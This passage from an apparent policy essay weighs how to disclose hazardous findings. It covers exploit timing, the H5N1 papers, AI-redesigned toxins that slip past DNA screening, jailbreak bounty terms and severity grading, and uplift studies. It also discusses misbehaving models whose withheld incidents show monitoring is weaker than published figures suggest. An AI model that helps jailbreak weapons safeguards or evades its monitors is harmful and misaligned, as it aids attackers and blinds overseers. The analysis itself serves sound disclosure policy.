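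The largest of these studies of attacks is Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed first to vendors or security companies. Attacks on flaws disclosed to everyone at once began sooner, reached more of the firms and ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

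In an article for the LSE's business blog, the two researchers interpret the attacks' earlier end as a sign that full disclosure also gets defences in place faster, after which attackers move on to other flaws. They therefore don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. That caution is justified, but an equal number of attacks doesn't imply equal harm. An attack in the first week is more likely to hit an unprotected target than one a year later, and the same number of attacks does more harm when spread across more firms if a single break-in causes most of the damage to a firm. Publicly disclosed flaws may also differ from privately reported ones in ways that affect how attackers use them.

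Full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws became public at the same time. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers take advantage of periods when security staff are overstretched. A conference that publishes dozens of attack papers on one day might create such a period.

Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 exploited flaws. When exploit code came out before a patch, criminals got a head start, and companies didn't treat the problem as more urgent. So even if publicizing a flaw puts pressure on vendors, publishing operational details such as exploit code may not add to that pressure.

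### Attacks that come before the patch

These studies used data from a time when attackers were slower. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw. That average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) now puts it at about −7 days, which means that exploitation begins, on average, about a week before the patch is released.

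Disclosure can still matter when the average is negative. The average would be −7 days if attackers exploited half of the flaws 20 days before the patch and the other half 6 days after it. Only the later attackers could have learned of the flaws from the patch or the announcement. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that 42% of exploited flaws were attacked before public disclosure. Secrecy could not have protected anyone from those attacks, but an earlier warning might have.

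The averages also cover only flaws that somebody exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but only about 0.8% of those disclosed. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, though some of that fall could reflect faster work by the agency that keeps the list. Rapid7 and Mandiant both sell protection against such attacks, but their figures show the same trend.

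Defenders have not sped up to match attackers. *The find-fix asymmetry* projects that organisations will still take about 55 days on average to fix a flaw. If so, software no longer meets the conditions that made early publication attractive, which were that a patch would exist within weeks and everyone would soon have it.

### Rebuilding a method from a description

Tiered access assumes that a general description is much less useful to an attacker than the operational detail. AI systems are weakening that assumption, at least for software. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known software flaws. It exploited 13 of them when given their public descriptions, and only one without them. The agent could search the web and may have found working exploits for some of the flaws there, so the experiment probably overstates what it could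 do from the descriptions alone.

Newer models are far more capable. According to *The find-fix asymmetry*, Anthropic's Mythos turned a published flaw into a working exploit within hours, without human help, under controlled conditions. A skilled person might have needed days or weeks. Real targets have defences that a test may leave out, but a company that publishes a short description is probably wrong to assume that attackers will need a month to work out the rest.

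There is less evidence that AI speeds up rediscovery when an attacker has no description to start from. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found their cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, but we can't estimate a rate from two labs with similar tools and the same target. If AI raised the rate from one rediscovery a year to four, a one-year embargo would provide an average of 90 days of secrecy instead of 231, while a three-month embargo would lose only 23 days. Faster rediscovery is therefore a reason to prefer short embargoes and to use them to fix the weaknesses.

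It may also be a reason to say less when announcing a discovery's existence, because for the first few months the description probably affects *r* more than anything else the discoverer controls. But software is an unusually easy case for AI, because an agent can run an attack, see that it failed and try again within seconds, whereas someone rebuilding a biological method has to wait for laboratory work.

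### The bird flu papers of 2011

Biologists argued about withholding methods long before AI labs did. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a virus with H5N1 genes that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

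That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. This amounted to tiered access, since health officials and scientists with a good reason would still get the full version. *Science* said its decision would depend on the government setting up a way to give them access.

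Nobody managed to set up a system for restricted access in time. It would have had to decide quickly which laboratories in which countries could see the details, and keep those details from spreading further. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting made up largely of flu researchers favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board reconsidered in March, after the teams had revised their papers and given it more information about the risks. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the dispute delayed publication of the details by about half a year.

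Supporters of publication said that health agencies could watch for the same mutations in wild birds and poultry. Critics replied that few countries sampled enough birds to notice the mutations in time, and that nobody had a quick way to protect people if they did. Shevlane and Dafoe argue similarly about viruses in general that if a vaccine is very hard to develop, publication loses one of the main ways it could help defenders.

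No one is known to have misused either paper, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because the feared misuse was a very rare event with enormous consequences. In 2012, using the methods required a well-equipped laboratory and years of training, so few potential attackers were capable enough to use the papers but still needed them. These requirements may matter less as AI systems get better at guiding people through laboratory work.

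### Redesigned toxins

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders to avoid supplying the genes for a toxin or a dangerous virus. Their software mostly looks for similarity to known sequences. In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software often failed to recognise it, although its predicted shape stayed much the same.

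Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers borrowed methods from software security. They told a small group of DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and government officials, and kept the finding confidential while the group developed and tested patches. The tests covered 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. In about July 2024, the researchers told the rest of the industry's main consortium, which has more than 40 members. They released a preprint that December and published the full paper in *Science* in October 2025. *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's summary page, says that the patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work like the originals.

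In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that all the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two, but that the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish. Some experts told the team that secrecy would prevent other people from building defences, while others said it should never share such information. When the team submitted the paper without its most sensitive details, the peer reviewers asked for some of them.

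Their solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, which decides who may have it. The paper and its supplement are public. They include the methods in general terms, the results and the team's first study of the problem, and more data than the preprint did. IBBIS controls three kinds of material:

| Restricted material | Why it might help an attacker |
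|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Saves the work of generating them |
| The sequences with their screening results | Also shows which ones the software missed |
| The complete code | Lets someone produce more |

Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says the process is meant to admit most people with a legitimate reason, and to give rejected applicants a list of reasons they can dispute. Successful applicants sign agreements with confidentiality terms. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the scheme running. The rules allow material to be released once the risk has passed, and allow another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

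Before publication, the team had arranged for a body with the money and authority to vet requests, which the bird flu papers lacked. The team had nearly two years to do this, and the information it was protecting was less dangerous. Nobody had made the redesigned toxins in the study or shown that they worked, and the tools for designing them were already public. The team itself said the restricted files would mainly save an attacker some effort. The scheme is therefore a good test of whether vetting is practical, but not of whether it could contain something as dangerous as a pandemic virus.

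The patch has also not reached everyone. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, note that many DNA providers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit obligation to screen orders. If one company refuses a customer, another may still fill the order. A new flaw may also affect many screening systems at once. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi (2026), in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, explain that these flaws often come from changes in biological understanding or from problems in public databases that many tools use. Their consortium has already coordinated responses to more than one such flaw and is setting up a permanent group to handle them.

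Others want to extend tiered access from research findings to tools and data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes stricter controls for riskier tools, while trying to keep access fair for legitimate users. Such restrictions could hinder defenders much more than in the toxin case. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers this possibility for a proposal to restrict data on dangerous pathogens. Scientists posted the first genome of the COVID-19 virus online on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence for a vaccine. A committee that took a week to approve requests would have more than tripled that time, unless it had vetted the vaccine makers in advance.

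## How labs and venues decide now

OpenAI had to devise its own procedure when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019. It released the smallest of four sizes in February and the larger ones in May, August and November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to develop common practices. Its 2021 white paper gave six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It also described alternatives to releasing work in stages. Researchers can wait until safeguards are ready, announce a publication date, wait for a trigger such as another group being about to publish, or set a date to reconsider the decision. Of these, an announced publication date is the easiest for outsiders to hold researchers to.

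The organisation also described unsolved problems. It is often unclear whom to warn about a technique such as realistic fake video, because no single company can fix the problem. Asking around could itself reveal that the technique exists. A company might also claim to be publishing responsibly when it is really protecting its trade secrets.

Labs now restrict whole models as well as findings. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice about a TIME article, gives GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples and raises the question of who should govern access to them.

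### The terms for reporting a jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders who find universal jailbreaks for weapons-related requests. Researchers must first be accepted into a private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications in April. It offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer all five of the programme's biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward.

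Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with weapons has similar terms, but its programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is much more open. The table draws mainly on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

| | OpenAI: biology | Anthropic: weapons | Anthropic: cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
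| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing the finding | The NDA forbids it | Only with express consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Payment | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Yes | No |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's two programmes differ more because of outside pressure than because of how severe the risks are. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5, when the company badly needed to show that it could handle reports.

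Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that developers need time to develop a fix, and there are other good reasons for some confidentiality. Researchers may be testing something the public doesn't have yet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for example, invited researchers to attack safeguards the company had not yet deployed. Instructions for making a weapon are also still dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them stops working.

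None of these reasons justifies indefinitely hiding the existence of a jailbreak or how long the developer took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a deadline passes. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. This last exception matters most for safety, because a jailbreak that works on several companies' models stays dangerous until all of them have blocked it.

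### Reporting outside the bounties

Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports from researchers outside its bounty programmes, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that such researchers have nowhere safe to disclose a weapons-related jailbreak directly to developers is slightly too strong in its case. The company's general bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the same policy gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic also invited outside reports of universal jailbreaks when it announced its weapons bounty. In the policy, it promises people who report security flaws in good faith a reply within three working days and protection from legal action. Since jailbreaks are out of scope, someone who reports one can't be sure that either promise applies.

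OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and directs researchers to its private campaigns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers and a legal complaint form that did not guarantee any action. Both let them report a single bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

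Both sides may be partly right, because a developer can block one family of jailbreaks without making the model resistant to all of them. A slow fix would be a reason for a longer embargo, but it wouldn't explain why a researcher should have no way to send Google the details.

Anthropic's general bounty also asks people who find security flaws to wait for the company's written confirmation before telling anyone, and sets no deadline for that confirmation. The company follows a stricter timetable when it finds flaws in other people's software. If the maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publishes when the deadline expires. Once a patch exists, it generally waits another 30 days before releasing full technical details. People who report flaws to Anthropic could reasonably ask for similar terms.

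Independent evaluators can sometimes set their own disclosure terms. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the non-profit Transluce gives developers advance notice of the most serious weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, but keeps its freedom to publish. It treats most behavioural problems in models separately, as flaws that outsiders are less likely to exploit and that often have no specific technical fix.

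### Who grades a jailbreak

Developers usually grade the jailbreaks that people report to them, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to understate severity, since companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. They also suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear that a written record would help someone sue them. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains why any particular company didn't reply, including SpaceXAI, which didn't answer Barton-Cooper's email.

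The dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026 showed what can happen when there is no agreed grade for a jailbreak's severity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that US officials heard within days of the model's release that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from the public entirely. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and objected that it had received only verbal evidence. The government replied that the report came from a highly credible partner, but outsiders had no way to tell who was right.

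When Fable 5 returned about the beginning of July, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale. Anthropic calls the resulting Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework an early draft. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
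| Breadth | It works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain it more easily |

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with a software flaw called Log4Shell. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but it would get level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

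A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger. But if a developer fixes the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, someone who reports a jailbreak privately may wait longer for a fix than someone who posts an equally powerful one online.

CNAS would rather have the US government do the grading. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and authorise public disclosure. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead, since this can change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak in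 its latest defences. In April, AISI found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

These agencies could compare jailbreaks across companies, and they would have no product to defend. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unfixed. Researchers might also hesitate to use a system that lets the government decide when they can publish.

### A clearing house for reports

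Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a published standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have a limited period to fix the flaw. After that, the clearing house would pay the researcher a bounty funded by the labs, help them publish and report how long each developer took. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already proposed a similar coordination centre. It also recommended that reports about harmful outputs include how often those outputs appear, which would make grading easier.

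The model for both proposals is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. A clearing house would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' systems, since one report would reach all the companies. But its collection of working attacks on the most capable models would attract thieves and intelligence agencies. Each developer it told would add to the chance of a leak, and developers of open-weight models could do little with the warning, so it might have to give some developers less detail than others. If the labs funded the clearing house, they could put pressure on the people grading them.

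One part of such a system, a shared form for reporting AI flaws, exists in an early version. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They had compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that each required different information and that people often had to report the same flaw separately to every company. With FLARE-AI, people can fill in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in all, and choose who receives it.

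At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, including CERT/CC through its reporting platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts review a report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. FLARE-AI helps researchers work out where to send a report, but it can't make a developer respond, and it doesn't change the terms of an NDA that a researcher has already signed.

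### What MLCommons published and withheld

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, faced a different decision in October 2026, because its jailbreak benchmark compared eight models instead of reporting one flaw. Buyers of AI systems need to know which models are weak, but attackers can use the same information. Maple and colleagues divided the material as follows.

| Published for each model | Published only as a pooled result for all eight models | Withheld from the public |
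|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Results for each type of hazard | Exact attacks, prompts and code |
| Overall fall in safety under attack | Results for each category of attack | Each model's results by hazard or category of attack |

They also published how the automated judge scored answers and how often it was wrong, but withheld its prompts and exact settings, partly for a reason unrelated to misuse. Developers who knew the test questions and the judge's settings could train their models to do well on the benchmark without making them any safer.

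For each type of hazard, Maple and colleagues considered six things:

- how severe the harm could be
- how many people it could affect
- whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content had a lawful use
- whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials
- how sophisticated the likely attackers were

They judged materials by the worst realistic harm because nobody can take back a published result. An average would hide the risk, since most people who read about a weapons jailbreak will do nothing with it, but one might kill thousands. The harm has to be realistic because almost any finding could contribute to a disaster in some imaginable chain of events, and a rule without that limit would justify withholding nearly everything.

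The criteria led to different plans for two of the most sensitive hazards. For weapons capable of mass harm, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results, because specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles for attackers. For content that sexually exploits children, MLCommons now expects to publish results for each model in later versions, even though such content has no lawful use, because child-safety experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

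It could not do so this time because the measurements weren't accurate enough. A member organisation had suggested publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition. The researchers had only 24 basic requests for each hazard and reused them with different jailbreaks, which adds less information than writing new requests. In the worst case, where the answer depends only on the request, a model that gave unsafe answers to 25% of them would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

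The judge's mistakes add an error that more requests would not remove. The share of answers it labels unsafe is

$$o = ps + (1-p)f$$

where *p* is the true share of unsafe answers, *s* is the share of these that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose the judge catches every unsafe answer. Model A gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and Model B 4% of the time, but the judge misreads A's style and wrongly flags 9% of its safe answers, compared with 5% of B's. The published rates would be 10.8% for A and 8.8% for B, so the safer model would look worse.

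This is an unusual but good reason for withholding a hazardous result. An inaccurate ranking could unfairly damage a company and send buyers to a more dangerous product. The reason is also temporary, since better measurements would remove it.

The compromise still gives attackers some help, because each model's overall fall in safety is public and shows which models were least resistant to known jailbreaks. MLCommons seems to have accepted this because a benchmark that didn't compare models would be of little use to anyone choosing between them.

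MLCommons made the final decisions after showing preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members and outside experts. All eight models were open-weight, so a developer could refuse publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. One member organisation has already used the controlled access to review how the attacks were implemented.

### A disclosure ladder and a committee

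MLCommons wrote its own procedure, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes one that any lab, funder or journal could use. That procedure begins with four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, evaluation methods and overall results |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without prompts, model weights or attack details that would add to a reader's capabilities |
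| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted people who want to check or attack the result |
| L3: delayed release | The fact that the material exists and the reason for the delay now, and the material later |

A project can use more than one level. MLCommons and the Microsoft team that studied redesigned toxins both combined L1 and L2. The ladder has no level for keeping a result's existence secret, though sometimes the most useful clue is that the result exists.

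The procedure for choosing a level is more original than the ladder. For each restriction, a committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the subject. They would have to record who could misuse the material and how, the likelihood and severity of that misuse, what would reduce the risk, which level applies, and when someone will reconsider the decision. Any omission would be a reason to refuse the restriction. Navaie therefore puts the burden of justification on the person who wants secrecy, while MLCommons does not presume full openness.

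The committee would also publish its members' names and a short record of the kinds of material it had restricted. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of members or a failure to reconsider on time. A second committee, with at least half of its members new to the case, would then review the decision.

These rules would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for hiding embarrassing results. But the lead researcher would help judge their own work, and up to half of the appeal committee could be people who made the original decision. Publishing members' names could also expose them to pressure from people who want the material. Navaie's paper is a proposal, and its trial so far scored eight existing papers against the wider code of research practice. The trial showed that people could apply the scoring consistently, but it didn't test whether committees would make good decisions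 about hazards.

### Announcing a weakness without the method

Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptography statement of 5 December 2026 resembles L3. The companies told the US government before saying anything publicly. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards.

Independent cryptographers couldn't check the discovery because the companies didn't name the affected algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's December 2026 report *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. But the agency had learned of the discovery from the American government. Its confirmation is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, although other researchers can't examine the reasoning behind it.

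Investors had to guess what was at risk, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies' choice of words can't be entirely to blame for the price fall, because official warnings had begun days earlier. Naming the safe algorithms might have prevented some of the alarm, but each name would also have narrowed an attacker's search.

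Withholding the method harmed defenders less here than withholding a jailbreak would, because a developer usually needs to see a jailbreak to defend against it. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, so an organisation could protect itself by switching to those, even if it didn't understand the attack. Cryptographers lose most from the secrecy, because they can't yet work out whether other systems share the weaknesses.

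### How withheld examples can mislead

Withholding can also affect whether readers should believe a lab's published safety claims about its own models. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim in October and saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

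METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But METR reached that view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone would therefore have trusted that monitoring too much.

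This can happen even if nobody means to mislead. Suppose a lab knows of 15 incidents in which a model misbehaved. It publishes ten, of which its monitoring caught nine. It withholds the other five, of which the monitoring caught only one, because they reveal how to avoid the monitoring. Readers see a success rate of 90%, while the true rate is 67%. Examples of safeguards failing are often the most hazardous to publish, so withholding hazardous details tends to remove evidence of failure.

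A lab can reduce this problem by publishing totals that include the withheld cases, or by letting an independent reviewer see everything and publish a judgement. METR has done such a review, but it depended on Anthropic granting access, and readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. Such outside checks may be rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its main claim, though ten papers scored by one person are weak evidence about the field.

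### Conferences and preprint servers

Researchers outside the large labs mostly publish at conferences and on preprint servers. The main machine-learning conferences ask authors to consider misuse but leave them a lot of freedom. NeurIPS began requiring a social impact statement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the next year. In the 2025 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors whether they had put safeguards on data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" if they gave a reason.

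ICML has required an impact statement in recent years, but authors who think nothing needs highlighting can use a standard sentence. ICLR has a code of ethics that tells researchers to avoid harm, and has encouraged, but not required, a separate ethics statement. Reviewers at these conferences can flag a paper for ethical review, and the programme chairs then decide what to do.

USENIX Security, to which the immobiliser researchers submitted their paper in 2013, has more developed rules because its authors regularly find exploitable flaws. Its 2025 edition required every paper to discuss ethics, and its reviewers consider how authors handled disclosure to the affected companies. It also introduced a policy under which authors share their code and data by default and have to justify any exception. The policy helps others check results, but it means authors have to justify withholding an attack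 tool and don't have to justify releasing one. Partnership on AI had warned of a similar conflict, in which a conference rejects a paper because its authors withheld data they thought it irresponsible to publish.

Conference review also tends to come too late. Authors can generally post a preprint before the conference has decided, so a hazardous method may have been public for months by the time a reviewer objects. The chairs can reject the paper, but they can't remove the preprint. Moderators at arXiv see papers before they are posted, but their written standards mainly concern whether a submission is scholarly and in the right subject. They also don't have the time or specialist knowledge to assess every possible misuse.

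### Who can challenge a decision

Most of these systems give more thought to the first decision than to what happens if someone disagrees with it.

| Finding | Who decides what becomes public | How someone can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons jailbreak reported through a bounty | The developer | No independent appeal |
| Cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | The researcher, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic | No independent appeal |
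| MLCommons benchmark result | MLCommons | A developer can refuse only if its licence or terms prohibit benchmarking |
| Conference paper | The authors, then the programme chairs | Authors usually have no appeal against rejection |
| Preprint on arXiv | The authors, then the moderators | Authors can appeal against rejection |
| Any result under Navaie's proposal | A committee with outside members | Anyone can ask for a second review of a restriction |

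Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals about a jailbreak's severity. Company leaders could overrule the expert only by signing off on the decision, and each override would appear in published statistics.

Existing and proposed appeals mostly help people who want more disclosure. None of these systems gives developers whose models share the flaw a paper describes, or people an attack would harm, a formal right to ask for a delay before publication. They can write to the authors informally if they hear about the paper.

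No general rule covers a dangerous capability that an outside researcher discovers in an open-weight model. Coordinated disclosure gives the researcher little guidance about whom to tell first or when to publish, because there may be no patch to wait for. The decision therefore usually falls to the researcher, who has the most to gain professionally from publishing.

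## Which findings carry over to research results

A researcher deciding alone about a hazardous result might look to studies of bans and takedowns, but some of their findings apply to technical results much better than others. The studies found that obstacles deter casual users more than committed ones, that banned communities often move elsewhere, that late removal achieves little, and that visible suppression can draw attention to its target.

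### Motivation and skill

Reddit's quarantines deterred newcomers more than members, and the campaign against Kiwi Farms drove away casual members more than the core. These studies compare people by motivation, whereas withholding operational detail about a dangerous method mainly stops people who lack skill. A person planning an attack is presumably committed but may still not know what to do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the militant group Boko Haram is training its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack plans. A missing technical step might stop these people even though a warning page would not.

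Withholding helps against committed novices if missing detail is what stops them, but does little against committed experts, who can supply the detail themselves. The closest evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI.

### What stops novices in biology

Results differ greatly between computer-based tasks and laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

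In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models without safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants attempted physical laboratory tasks that model how a virus is made from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

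So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped a little, but they didn't make most novices competent virologists.

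The 6.6% completion rate matters as much as the lack of a difference between the groups, because it means five untrained people finished using only public information. They might not have been able to make a dangerous virus on their own, since they had an equipped laboratory and materials, and nobody asked them to combine the tasks into one project. But stopping 93% of novices is not very reassuring if a single success would be a disaster.

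One explanation for the models' weak effect is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice also contributed. They examined chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and a method on paper, then join the fragments by hand.

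| People in the language-model group | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Hong and colleagues counted 56 people as requesting the right materials. Only 21% of them succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested several wrong fragments. Among the 29 who had a workable design, 41% succeeded. If all 60 participants had started with a workable design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

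That is probably too optimistic, because people who found the right design may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that correct instructions, which a lab keeps back when it withholds operational detail, would have helped these novices considerably. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so novices may now be able to get from a chatbot what a paper leaves out.

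Researchers disagree about how much protection the remaining hands-on work gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that novices can learn techniques such as pipetting within weeks, even unsupervised, and that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, by contrast, takes years of experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives more weight to practical difficulties and identifies the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely point of failure. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to both views. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive through several rounds of growth, which the researchers had expected to be hard, but few people in either group completed the later tasks.

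Amazon tested planning instead of laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, collected attack plans from 527 non-experts, some using an unreleased model and others only public tools. Experts scored the plans without knowing which were which. The model gave what the researchers call material uplift for radiological weapons, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. (Amazon then added safeguards and reports that the model no longer crossed the threshold.)

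Amazon's test was strict because the model had to improve both new and existing plans, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scoring range. The test could easily have missed a smaller but real benefit in biology. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect what experts thought would work.

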